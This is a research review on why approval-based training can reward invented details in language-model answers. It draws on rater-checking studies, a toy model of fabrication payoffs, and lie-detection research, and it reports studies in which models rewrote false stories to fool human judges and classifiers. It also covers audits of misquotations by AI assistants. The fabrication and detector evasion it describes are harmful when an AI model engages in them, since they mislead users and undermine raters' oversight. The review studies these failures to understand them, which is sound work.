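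The results varied by model and task. On questions from HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B's correct facts per answer rose from 4.6 to 6.2, and its wrong ones fell slightly, from 2.4 to 2.1. On biographies, Qwen2.5 7B's wrong facts per answer fell from 23.1 to 15.5, but its correct facts also fell, from 20.9 to 17.5, and it answered 59 per cent of the questions, down from 73.

Another option is to limit how much training changes the model. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward that, like Wang and colleagues', is given only if retrieved documents support everything in the answer. It adds the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model, which is meant to preserve the correct answers that the model could already give. Wang and colleagues had removed that penalty, which may be one reason their models' answers became so much shorter.

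The refusals that Wang and colleagues trained also depended on the wording of the prompt. In one experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. Without this instruction in the test prompts, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions. The researchers advise developers who want a model to admit ignorance to put the instruction in its system prompt, the standing text it receives before each conversation.

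## How often raters and users check details

Approval training discourages an invented detail only when a rater catches it, which usually requires looking the detail up. Few studies have measured how often people do this, and most of those count how often people hover over or click a citation. Hovering or clicking takes much less effort than finding the right passage and comparing it with the claim, so these counts probably overstate careful checking, although they miss people who look a claim up elsewhere.

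### Hovering over citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations make people trust a chatbot more. They paid 303 people, recruited through the research website Prolific, to ask GPT-4 ten questions each on any subject. Each answer had at most three sentences and came with zero, one or five citations. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

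Each citation was a number that showed a web address when a participant hovered over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, which came from a Google search for the text of the answer. Others got random addresses, which came from searches for earlier participants' questions.

| Citations per answer | Average trust | Participants who checked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | – |
| One | 8.10 | 24 of 96 (25%) |
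| Five | 8.17 | 59 of 101 (58%) |

Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8 per cent. About 42 per cent of the participants who saw citations checked at least one. Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation as a check, so these participants may have seen only a web address, and the researchers do not report how many opened a page. Participants trusted answers with five citations about as much as answers with one, but checked them more. Some of those checks could have been accidental, since it is easier to hover over one of five citation numbers by mistake than over a single number.

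Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with no citations, while random citations raised it by only 0.126 points (0.268 less than relevant ones). The standard error of the increase from random citations, estimated here from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, is about 0.1, so that increase could easily be due to chance. The regression also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

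Participants also gave lower ratings to answers they had checked. Ding and colleagues infer that people check answers they already distrust, but seeing an irrelevant address could also have lowered their trust. Any such effect was brief, because people who had checked a random citation did not rate later answers lower. Few people used the citations to verify anything, so any extra trust came mostly from seeing that an answer had citations. Research on lying helps to explain this.

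### Clicks on sources

Outside experiments, people seem to open sources even less often. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed web browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a model-written summary that appears above the results and links to its sources. People clicked one of those links in about 1 per cent of visits to pages with an Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without an Overview.

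The 1 per cent is probably a little low, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links in each Overview and collected the Overviews in April, by which time Google might have changed some of them. Many searches also need no checking, for example when someone wants to confirm something they half remember.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students a task closer to a rater's. The students used nine AI assistants and judged whether the answers were accurate, without being told to look at the references. They hovered over and clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at rates of about 22 and 12 per cent. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with assistants whose references were less accurate. The sample is too small to compare the assistants, but the low rates suggest that asking people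 to judge accuracy does not lead them to check sources routinely.

### Votes for answers with citations

If users rarely open citations, an answer whose citations don't support its claims should win almost as many votes as one whose citations do. The data in *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) can test this. They come from a section of Chatbot Arena for models with web search, which gathered 12,652 votes in seven weeks.

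Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to split the replies in about 800 conversations into claims and label the page cited for each claim as supporting it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. They then added the number of citations of each type to the formula that predicts which of two answers a rater will prefer. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Under the formula, an answer one unit ahead in either type, on the researchers' normalised scale, would win about 57 per cent of votes (calculated from the coefficients). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

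These correlations have other possible explanations. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every type. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were to pages on a related subject, or supported a claim that went only slightly beyond the page, so even a user who opened them might have missed the problem. The result for contradicting citations is harder to interpret, because users may have caught some of them or there may have been too few to measure. The votes are also noisy. On a sample of 100, experts agreed with users 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

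A preference for citations would do less harm if chatbots that cite more were also more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models, all told to cite their sources, and found no significant correlation between how often a model cited something and how often it was right. GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8 per cent and an accuracy of 85.0 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro had a citation rate of 84.7 per cent and an accuracy of 93.7 per cent. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but users clearly can't rely on the presence of a citation as a sign that an answer is right.

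### Errors that paid annotators miss

Developers often pay people to rate answers, and these raters may check details more often than members of the public do. No major developer appears to publish how often its raters look up details or how long they spend on each answer. OpenAI has described some of its instructions to raters, but these don't show what the raters did. The best evidence comes from academic studies that hired similar workers.

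*Style Over Substance* (2023) compared ratings of several types of answer, some of which contained factual errors. Crowdworkers gave similar scores to the types with errors, which suggests that they did little fact-checking. Experts checked more, though imperfectly. GPT-4 also noticed some errors, but it gave answers with several minor factual errors an Elo score of 1206 and short, correct answers a score of 1096. By the Elo formula, the flawed answers would win about 65 per cent of comparisons between the two. Noticing errors therefore protects against fabrication only if the judge also gives them enough weight.

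Confident writing makes errors harder to judge. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested generated answers that varied in assertiveness. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness affected how they marked errors. The overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The paper found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, which would make this problem worse during training.

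Screening and bonuses don't guarantee careful work either. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowdworkers to look for errors in summaries. The study screened the workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check, a test of whether they were reading properly. The check was meant to be easy, but only 24 per cent of the workers passed, while two language models did. The paper concludes that crowdworkers are unsuitable for evaluating long texts when the task may be subjective.

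Crowdworkers can also mark errors that aren't there. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 passages that crowdworkers had marked as containing errors and judged only 45.3 per cent of the annotations correct, although the workers had passed a qualifying task. If raters often penalise true details, training on their approval does less to favour true details over invented ones.

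### How long a check takes

Passages in QuALITY average 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Raters in Wen and colleagues' QuALITY experiment had three minutes, enough to read about 750 words, or a fifth of an average passage, if they spent none of that time on the question or the model's argument.

A rater with a search function could look for a quotation in seconds. But an exact search would also miss a real quotation if the model had changed one word, and it would not help much with a paraphrase.

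Answers with citations are easier to check because the rater knows where to look. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, trained 34 people to check answers from four search engines that write their own replies. The annotators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness, then compared every sentence with the pages it cited. They took about four minutes per answer and earned $1 for each. The citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of sentences, and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

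Before checking the citations, the same annotators had rated the answers' usefulness at an average of 4.50 out of 5. YouChat, the engine with the least accurate citations, got the highest usefulness rating, and Bing Chat, the one with the most accurate, got the lowest. The correlation between citation accuracy and usefulness across the four engines was −0.96, though with only four points that could be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that the more accurate engines copied text from their sources even when it didn't answer the question. If so, the low ratings may have been fair, but a model trained on such ratings would still learn to depart from its sources.

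Checking is faster when the evidence is already beside the claim. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) describes a study in which annotators saw each sentence next to short extracts from its sources, with the cited words highlighted. The annotators earned $2.55 for five answers, at a rate of $16 an hour, which implies about two minutes per answer. The researchers told them they didn't need to visit other websites.

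Sentences that paraphrased a source took over 40 per cent longer to verify than direct quotations. When GPT-4 wrote answers without sources and another program added citations afterwards, verification took up to three times as long. These answers also had 3.14 citations to check per cited sentence, compared with 1.19 for quotations.

Many current answers have long lists of sources. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found a median of 10 to 12 citations per English answer from ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews and Perplexity, a search engine based on language models. ChatGPT's answers about medication and treatment guidelines had the longest lists. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which covers health, politics and the environment, found an average of 9 citations per answer, counting only answers with citations. Spending 30 seconds on each of ten sources would take a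 user five minutes. Reading all ten in full would take 40 minutes if each had 1,000 words. Neither estimate includes time to check whether the sources are right.

These times allow a rough estimate of the cost of checking a whole training set. Wen and colleagues trained their general reward model on 38,716 comparisons, which contain 77,432 answers if each compares two replies. At four minutes and $1 per answer, checking them all would take about 5,200 hours and cost about $77,000. A large company could afford that, so money alone may not explain why raters check so little. But many of those answers have no citations, so raters would have to find the evidence themselves, which takes longer and may require expertise.

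### When fabrication pays

How much checking would be enough to discourage fabrication? The simple model below is made up for illustration and does not come from a published study. Suppose that an answer gains approval g if it includes an invented detail and the rater doesn't catch it, and loses L if the rater does. If the rater catches it with probability c, the average effect on approval is

(1 − c) × g − c × L

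This is positive when c is below g/(g + L). With g = 1 and L = 4, the penalty for a caught invention is four times the reward for an uncaught one, and the threshold is 20 per cent.

| Chance that the rater catches the detail | Average effect on approval (g = 1, L = 4) |
|---|---|
| 1% | +0.95 |
| 10% | +0.50 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 40% | −1.00 |

Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues checked 9.8 per cent of answers. If half of those checks had exposed an invention, c would be about 5 per cent and the average effect +0.75. At that rate, the average effect would be negative only if the penalty for a caught invention were more than 19 times the gain from an uncaught one.

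Ratings that compare two answers can't impose such a large penalty, because an answer can do no worse than lose. Suppose that an unnoticed invented reference raises an answer's chance of winning from 50 to 57 per cent, the gain calculated from the Search Arena coefficients for a one-unit lead in irrelevant citations. Suppose also that an answer always loses if raters catch the invention. Then g is 7 points and L is 50, so fabrication raises the overall chance of winning if raters catch fewer than about 12 per cent of inventions.

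Training can make invented details more common even if the model has no estimate of these numbers and no intention to deceive. During training, the model writes many answers, and some contain invented details by chance or because of patterns learned in pretraining. Suppose 100 answers contain an invented figure and raters catch 10 of them. With g = 1 and L = 4, the 90 uncaught figures add 90 to the total reward and the 10 caught ones subtract 40, a net gain of 50, so training makes invented figures more common.

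A reward model can weaken the deterrent further. If it can't distinguish true details from invented ones, it gives both the same average score, so the approval that true details earn also raises the score of invented ones. Suppose that a quarter of the details in its training data are invented and that raters never penalise true ones. Adding a detail then still raises the score on average as long as raters catch fewer than 80 per cent of the inventions, which is 20 per cent of all details.

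The model also predicts that if raters catch wrong dates more easily than wrong mechanisms, and the reward model learns the difference, the policy should shift towards inventing mechanisms. The number of details matters too. A rater with a 5 per cent chance of catching each invented detail has a 23 per cent chance of catching at least one of five, which is above the 20 per cent threshold. If five details earn no more reward than one, the policy therefore does better with one. The trust ratings that Ding and colleagues collected fit the assumption that extra details earn no more, but Search Arena's users preferred answers with more citations.

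The comparison so far has been between inventing a detail and leaving it out. If the policy knows a true detail that is just as persuasive, that detail earns g without the risk, so inventing one is worse whenever c is above zero. The threshold therefore matters mainly for questions the policy can't answer. On those questions, c probably falls during training, because raters catch clumsy inventions first and the ones that survive should be harder to catch. Fabrication would then earn even more reward. This is consistent with the higher false positive rates that Wen and colleagues measured. A developer could estimate c by planting known false details in answers and counting how many its raters mark down.

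## Checkable detail as a sign of truth in research on lying

Few raters look details up, so details must persuade them in some other way. In the late 1980s, the psychologists Bell and Loftus asked mock jurors to judge cases in which eyewitnesses contradicted one another, and varied how much detail the witnesses gave. In a negligence case, the amount of detail on each side affected which witnesses the jurors believed and how much they blamed each party. In a robbery and murder case, the amount of detail in the prosecution eyewitness's testimony affected how credible jurors found the witnesses and their judgments of guilt. Some jurors inferred that a witness who could recall trivial details must also remember the culprit well.

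Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe, in which people who identified a culprit correctly were less accurate about peripheral details. It also describes four studies by Bell and Jones (1994), in which minor details had no significant effect on judgments of honesty. Trivial details may therefore improve how people judge a witness's memory more than how they judge the witness's honesty.

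When asked directly, people disagree about whether detail is a sign of honesty. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people. About 35 per cent thought liars give less detail than honest people, and 37 per cent thought they give more. For superfluous detail, 57 per cent thought liars give more. This fits the QuALITY experiment, in which raters dismissed irrelevant evidence but accepted evidence that seemed to support the answer.

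### When detail does indicate honesty

On average, truthful accounts contain more detail than lies. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) reports a meta-analysis of 40 studies that scored statements mainly on sensory details and details of time and place. Honest people scored an average of 0.55 standard deviations higher than liars (d = 0.55). If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen honest person would outscore a randomly chosen liar about 65 per cent of the time.

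Liars may give fewer details because they have no perceptions of an invented event to draw on, but they also hold back details they do know. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment in which all participants carried out the same mission and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewer asked only what they had done, so the liars could answer truthfully, but they still gave fewer details than the honest participants.

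In *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022) think that the total amount of detail is unsuitable for catching liars, although it appears to be the most diagnostic verbal cue. This is because an interviewer can't count details while listening, and a liar who knows that detail is taken as a sign of truth can add more. They recommend looking at the type of detail instead.

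A difference between groups is also weak evidence about any one person. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) gives figures for a widely used checklist of 19 features of truthful accounts, several of which concern detail. A threshold that caught 95 per cent of lies would flag 75 per cent of true statements, and one that flagged only 1 per cent of true statements would catch fewer than 9 per cent of lies.

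### The verifiability approach

In 2014, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher proposed the verifiability approach, which counts the details that an investigator could check and treats a low number, or a low share of all details, as a sign of lying. They argued that liars want to give many details because they believe a detailed story sounds honest, but fear that an investigator will check those details. Liars can get around this by giving plenty of details that nobody can check.

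| A detail counts as verifiable if it describes | Example |
|---|---|
| An activity with an identifiable person | Visiting the doctor with a parent |
| An event that an identifiable person witnessed | Phoning the doctor while someone else was in the room |
| Something that a camera probably recorded | Entering a pharmacy that has CCTV |
| Something that left a digital or physical trace | A phone call, a card payment or a receipt |

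Vrij, Fisher and Leal give the example of someone who says they spent the afternoon shopping with a friend called Fred and bought trousers and two pairs of shoes. They count nine verifiable details in the sentence and one source for checking them, Fred.

Verifiable details also differ in how easy they are to check. Nahari and Nisin (2019), in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, point out that the police can check a named person at once, but must first ask who "a neighbour" was. They predicted that liars who mention other people would prefer not to name them. They also predicted that liars would describe what they saw and heard without giving a time and place, because nobody can check a sight or sound without knowing where and when it occurred.

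*The Verifiability Approach*, by Palena, Caso and colleagues, combined 20 comparisons from 14 studies, covering 1,532 people. Truth tellers gave more verifiable details than liars, with g = 0.42 (g is a version of d that corrects for small samples). On the same assumptions as before, a randomly chosen truth teller would give more of them than a randomly chosen liar about 62 per cent of the time. When interviewers asked people to include details that could be checked, g rose to 0.80, which raises that figure to about 71 per cent. Truth tellers usually add such details when asked, and liars mostly don't.

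The theory predicts that liars give fewer verifiable details than honest people and more unverifiable ones. The evidence supports the first prediction, but Vrij, Fisher and Leal note that liars don't give more unverifiable details.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher found a difference of d = 1.14 in their original study of people who knew that investigators would check their statements. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues repeated the study with 72 people in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*. All the participants wrote that they had spent their time on ordinary campus activities, but the liars had stolen an exam. The difference was 0.50, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.98. Brennen and Magnussen add that most studies of the approach were too small, that its inventors co-authored many of those with the largest effects, and that nobody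 had yet demonstrated it in the field.

A recent test shows that much can depend on warning people that someone might check their details. For *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026) asked 410 people to write to their doctor for a sick note. Half described a case of COVID-19 they had had, and the other half made one up. The researchers gave the warning to some people in each group.

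| Group | Details in total | Verifiable details | Average share verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, warned | 25.3 | 11.0 | 48% |
| Honest, not warned | 19.0 | 4.7 | 27% |
| Faking, warned | 14.9 | 2.3 | 18% |
| Faking, not warned | 9.1 | 2.4 | 28% |

Without the warning, the share of verifiable details was the same for honest people and fakers. The fakers who received the warning wrote about six more details than the other fakers, but no more verifiable ones, which is what the liar's dilemma predicts. (The article's text has the warned fakers giving a higher share than the unwarned ones, but its averages show the opposite.)

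Fakers don't always behave this way. Ribatti and colleagues cite a study by Boskovic and colleagues in which the warning led people who were faking symptoms to write longer statements containing false but checkable details. Ribatti and colleagues did not check the details in their own study, so an invented doctor's appointment counted as much as a real one. The approach measures whether someone could check a detail, and it works only if liars are reluctant to invent such details.

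### Which assumptions hold for a language model

Treating checkable detail as a sign of truth depends on several facts about people who lie: they fear that someone will check, they find it hard to invent details, they have no memory of the event, and they have a reputation to lose.

Language models have no direct equivalent of a liar's fear of being checked. A training penalty for inventions that raters catch could have a similar effect, but raters probably catch too few. If they caught many more of the checkable ones, models might learn to avoid inventing checkable details, as human liars tend to, and the verifiability approach might begin to work on their fabrications.

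Inventing details also takes a model little extra effort. Vrij and colleagues say that liars keep their stories simple partly because they may have to repeat them without contradicting themselves, while also watching their own behaviour and the interviewer's reactions. A model can write "Josiah Pellowe" about as easily as "another surgeon", and its earlier replies stay in its input for the rest of the conversation. Its inventions are easier to detect when someone asks the same question in separate conversations, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

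A model has not lived through the events it describes, so it has no memories of them to make a true account more detailed than a false one. Its training does leave something a little like memory, since it is more likely to get a fact right if the fact appeared often in the training text. But this affects whether details are correct more than how many there are. The model that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on detailed biographies wrote detailed biographies even when it was likely to get the details wrong.

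As for reputation, a person whom others catch lying may lose their trust for years. A model usually carries nothing from one user's complaint into the next user's conversation, unless the developer trains on the complaint. The developer has a reputation to protect, but this affects the model's answers only through decisions about training and testing. (Whether a model can intend to deceive anyone is a separate question.)

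None of the four assumptions therefore holds for a language model as it does for a person, and a model can invent exactly the kind of detail that distinguishes honest people from liars. The vinegar answer names a ship, a year, a surgeon who repeated the trial, and a book, all of which a reader could check. It gives the surgeon's full name, which Nahari and Nisin would expect a liar to leave out, so by these standards the invented surgeon makes the answer look more honest. The invented open-access quotation in the QuALITY experiment also looks more honest by these standards, because it had a named researcher, a year and a sum of money to one decimal place.

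The coding rules are still useful as a guide to what to look up. In police interviews, the methods that compare a statement with independent evidence have the strongest results. Vrij and colleagues report d = 1.06 across eight studies of one such method, in which interviewers reveal their evidence strategically. Part of that result comes from liars' evasions, which a model may not show, but if an answer contradicts the record, that counts against the answer whatever the cause.

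### Models that rewrite false stories

Several experiments have tested whether language models can give false statements the features of true ones. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used 243 true stories about recent events in people's lives and 262 false ones. The writers of the false stories saw only a short summary of someone else's experience and imagined the rest.

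GPT-4-turbo rewrote each false story to look truthful. In one version, the prompt explained the verifiability approach and told the model to add only unverifiable details. In a story about a trip to Italy, the plain log cabin became "quaint" and stood by a lake that shimmered in the moonlight, and the brochures became old, faded ones from a drawer. So when instructed, the model could follow the strategy the theory attributes to human liars.

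The researchers asked 981 people to judge the stories. Those who rated how truthful each story was did no better than chance on the originals. Those who rated only how detailed each story was gave the true originals higher ratings than the false ones (d = 0.30). When GPT-4-turbo had rewritten the false stories without the extra guidance, the gap in detail ratings shrank to d = 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant, though a drop that small could be due to chance. People who judged truthfulness rated the rewritten false stories as more truthful than the true ones (d = −0.25).

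Kleinberg and colleagues report that neither way of judging beat chance on the version with added unverifiable details, but their published averages and effect sizes for that version don't match. A second study, in which GPT-4o rewrote the false stories, gives clearer evidence. When the prompt explained that readers would treat detail as a sign of truth, the gap in detail ratings between true and false stories disappeared (d = −0.04). When the prompt instead explained how to fool a simple computer classifier, people could still tell the stories apart by their detail (d = 0.36). The rewriting therefore worked best when the prompt named the cue that readers would use.

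Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared models with people at this task. They used a classifier that was right about 78 per cent of the time, and chose only stories from the same collection that it had judged correctly with at least 80 per cent confidence. Human volunteers and Llama 3.3, an open model, each had up to ten attempts at rewriting a story to change the classifier's verdict, and saw the classifier's confidence after each attempt.

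| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look false | 52.2% | 4.2% |

To make a story look true, people added sensory and contextual features and cut words about thinking. They did the reverse to make a story look false, as theories of lying predict. But Llama 3.3 added these features and cut words about thinking whether it was supposed to make the story look true or false.

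To find out whether this was just how the model writes, Pfründer and colleagues ran a control in which they asked it to paraphrase the stories without mentioning lying. It made 35.4 per cent of the false stories look true in a single attempt, compared with 53.8 per cent on the first attempt when the prompt asked for this. Some of this could be chance, because the researchers had selected stories with extreme scores, and any change to such a story tends to make its score less extreme. Even so, part of the effect seems to come from the model's ordinary way of writing.

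The features that make a story look true to a classifier can differ from the details an investigator could verify. In one published example, a writer described picking up a niece at around 9am and taking her to breakfast. The human volunteer's version kept the time, while Llama 3.3's version dropped it and added that they savoured the treat, which gave the story more atmosphere but left an investigator less to check.

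Pfründer and colleagues suggest that the model has not learned the statistical patterns of deceptive writing, possibly because it was trained to give helpful and honest answers. They did not test a version from before that training, so it is unclear whether the training is the cause. They also attacked only one classifier. Llama 3.3 was the most effective of the three open models they tried.

In the main tests in both papers, researchers gave a model a false story and told it to make the story convincing. The results show that a model can supply the signs of honesty when asked. They don't show how often a model invents details without being told to when it answers a question, or whether those details can be checked. Neither team measured whether approval training makes a model better at this.

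### Models as judges of honesty

Developers also use language models as judges, including to produce the feedback that trains other models. If these judges treat detail as a sign of truth, they could reward invented details, as hurried human raters do. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three models could tell true statements from false ones, using statements from courtroom recordings, people's descriptions of someone they liked or disliked, and hotel reviews. The models gave a verdict and then a reason for it.

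All three models cited specific detail as a reason for some verdicts, and those verdicts were right between 57 and 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the kind of statement. The cue worked best on the courtroom statements, where all three models were right at least 73 per cent of the time. Miah and colleagues think this is because testimony tends to contain detailed accounts of events, places and actions.

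Llama 3.1 8B cited detail or the lack of it when judging 86 hotel reviews. It called all 67 reviews that lacked detail deceptive, although 13 were genuine. It called the other 19 truthful because of their specific details, but paid writers had made up 7 of those reviews. Someone writing a fake review can easily invent details, and a real guest may have little to say.

The models gave these reasons after their verdicts, so the reasons may not be what led to the verdicts. Some independent support comes from the earlier finding that GPT-4 rated answers with several minor factual errors above short, correct ones, although those answers differed in length as well as detail.

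Miah and colleagues tested only statements written or spoken by people, so their results don't show how these judges would treat a reference or statistic that another model had invented. The hotel reviews are probably the closest comparison because, like a model's answers, they could include any amount of invented detail, and their writers had no reason to fear that anyone would check.

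## Invented and altered quotations in AI summaries of news and documents

A direct quotation should match its source word for word, so anyone who has the source can check it. AI assistants that search the web usually link to their sources, which should make this easy. Few users open the links, but journalists checked the quotations in two studies.

### The BBC's test

In December 2024 the BBC asked OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. It asked the assistants to use BBC News articles where possible and lifted the block that normally keeps them off its website. BBC journalists who knew the topics rated the answers and found significant issues in 51 per cent of them. Pete Archer, who runs the BBC's work on generative AI, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy, but perhaps not that much.

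The BBC published the results in February 2025. According to Owen (2025), the BBC's report said that 13 per cent of the quotations from its articles were altered or absent from the article cited. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reports that the journalists found eight faulty quotations and that 62 answers contained quotations from the BBC. Eight is 13 per cent of 62, so the BBC seems to have divided the number of faulty quotations by the number of answers containing quotations. If some answers had more than one quotation, fewer than 13 per cent of the quotations were faulty.

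Eight cases are also too few for a precise rate. Even if each was in a different answer, the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the counts, is about 7 to 23 per cent. None of the eight came from ChatGPT, but that could easily be chance.

### The study by 22 broadcasters

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then worked with the BBC on a larger version. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, October 2025) covers 22 organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, each organisation put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and the broadcasters did not choose them to cause mistakes. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

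The 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to local ones, without knowing which assistant had written each. They counted an issue as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. On the shared questions, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 per cent had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy (20 per cent) and missing context (14 per cent).

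The journalists also rated direct quotations, comparing the words and the speaker with the cited source. Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained a quotation. The percentages below are calculated from the EBU's counts. The journalists rated the remaining answers in each row "don't know".

| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant issues | Minor issues | No issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4.2% | 22.6% | 70.5% |
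| Perplexity | 311 | 10.6% | 25.7% | 61.7% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 10.7% | 24.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20.3% | 35.5% | 34.1% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12.2% | 27.6% | 55.4% |

Of the answers that included a quotation, about one in eight could mislead a reader about what someone had said, and about 40 per cent had a fault of some kind. Of all answers, including those that quoted nobody, 4.7 per cent had significant quotation issues.

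The EBU's 12 per cent and the BBC's 13 per cent measure different things. The BBC counted any altered or absent quotation from its own articles, while the EBU counted answers in which a faulty quotation from any source was serious enough to mislead. If the EBU had also counted minor faults, as the BBC did, its figure would be about 40 per cent, so the similar numbers don't show that accuracy stayed the same. Some of the minor faults may come from translation, since most of the organisations worked in languages other than English and a translated quotation can't match the original word for word.

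The EBU compared the BBC's ratings of 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second to see whether the assistants had improved. The share with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent, a drop too large to put down to chance. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31 to 25 per cent, which chance could explain. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from Gemini and Copilot. The comparison has no separate figure for quotations.

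The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which may have made the improvement in the second round look smaller than it was. The second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, because 22 organisations had to agree on the questions well in advance. Assistants do badly on such stories, so asking less about them may have made the improvement look larger.

The ratings probably miss some errors. Project teams reviewed every issue that a journalist had marked as significant, which would remove false alarms more reliably than it would find errors the journalist had overlooked. Journalists reported that working through a single answer could take several hours. Neither study rated summaries written by people, so the results don't show whether the assistants misquote more often than reporters. The figures are for products from 2024 and mid-2025, and ChatGPT's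 free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published its report.

### How a quotation goes wrong

The two organisations published the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) alongside the report. It catalogues the errors that journalists had found, including four faults in quotations: inventing them, altering them, giving the wrong speaker, and failing to mark copied words as a quotation. Altered quotations include paraphrases placed in quotation marks and quotations with a few changed words, which the table lists separately.

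| Fault | What the assistant wrote | What the source has |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Gemini quoted a description of Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU". | The cited page does not contain the phrase. |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks | Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". | She said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". |
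| Words changed | Perplexity quoted a statement on Türkiye that EU membership criteria "remain unmet". | The European Parliament's statement was that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". |
| Wrong speaker | ChatGPT quoted Volodymyr Zelensky as calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". | The words were those of Yulia Svyrydenko, then a minister, and the cited page names her. |
| No quotation marks | Perplexity mixed copied wording with paraphrase in an answer about Zelensky's clothes. | The American broadcaster NPR thought that this could count as plagiarism. |

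The paraphrase of Graham keeps her meaning but loses her tone. The altered statement on Türkiye turns a refusal to bargain over the criteria into a finding that Türkiye has not met them.

In another example, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as describing American tariffs as a "stupid trade war". He had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the Canadian evaluator thought this was probably the source of the mistake. If so, ChatGPT combined a reporter's words with Trudeau's and presented them as a direct quotation.

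Missing knowledge explains these errors less well than it explains invented birthdays, because the cited page often contained the right words. But the model may have received only an extract of the page from a search tool, much as the training code in the QuALITY experiment passed on only the start of each text. The studies could examine only the finished answers, so they can't show whether a model miscopied a sentence or never received it.

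When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer contained three faulty quotations. Perplexity invented one from the collectors' union and another from the city council, and reworded one from Graham. It put two of the three under the heading "Key Quotes", each with a number linking to a BBC article, so a reader would reasonably assume that they came from the article.

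Searching the cited page for the quoted words would expose an invented or altered quotation, but not one attributed to the wrong speaker, such as "balanced and fair", which does appear on the page. A reader would have to check who said it. Where quotation marks are missing, a reader has no sign that the words are a quotation. The EBU gives examples of each fault but does not count them, so it's unclear which is most common.

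### Whether faulty quotations support wrong answers

Some of these quotations supported answers that were broadly right. Graham did complain about pay cuts of up to £8,000, and Türkiye is not in the EU. Neither study reports how often a faulty quotation supported a false conclusion, but the EBU's totals set a rough limit on that number.

The journalists marked 464 answers as having significant factual inaccuracies and 128 as having significant quotation issues. Answers with at least one of these faults made up 20 per cent of the total, which is between 529 and 555 answers after allowing for rounding. Since 464 and 128 add up to 592, between 37 and 63 answers must have had both faults, or 29 to 49 per cent of those with quotation issues.

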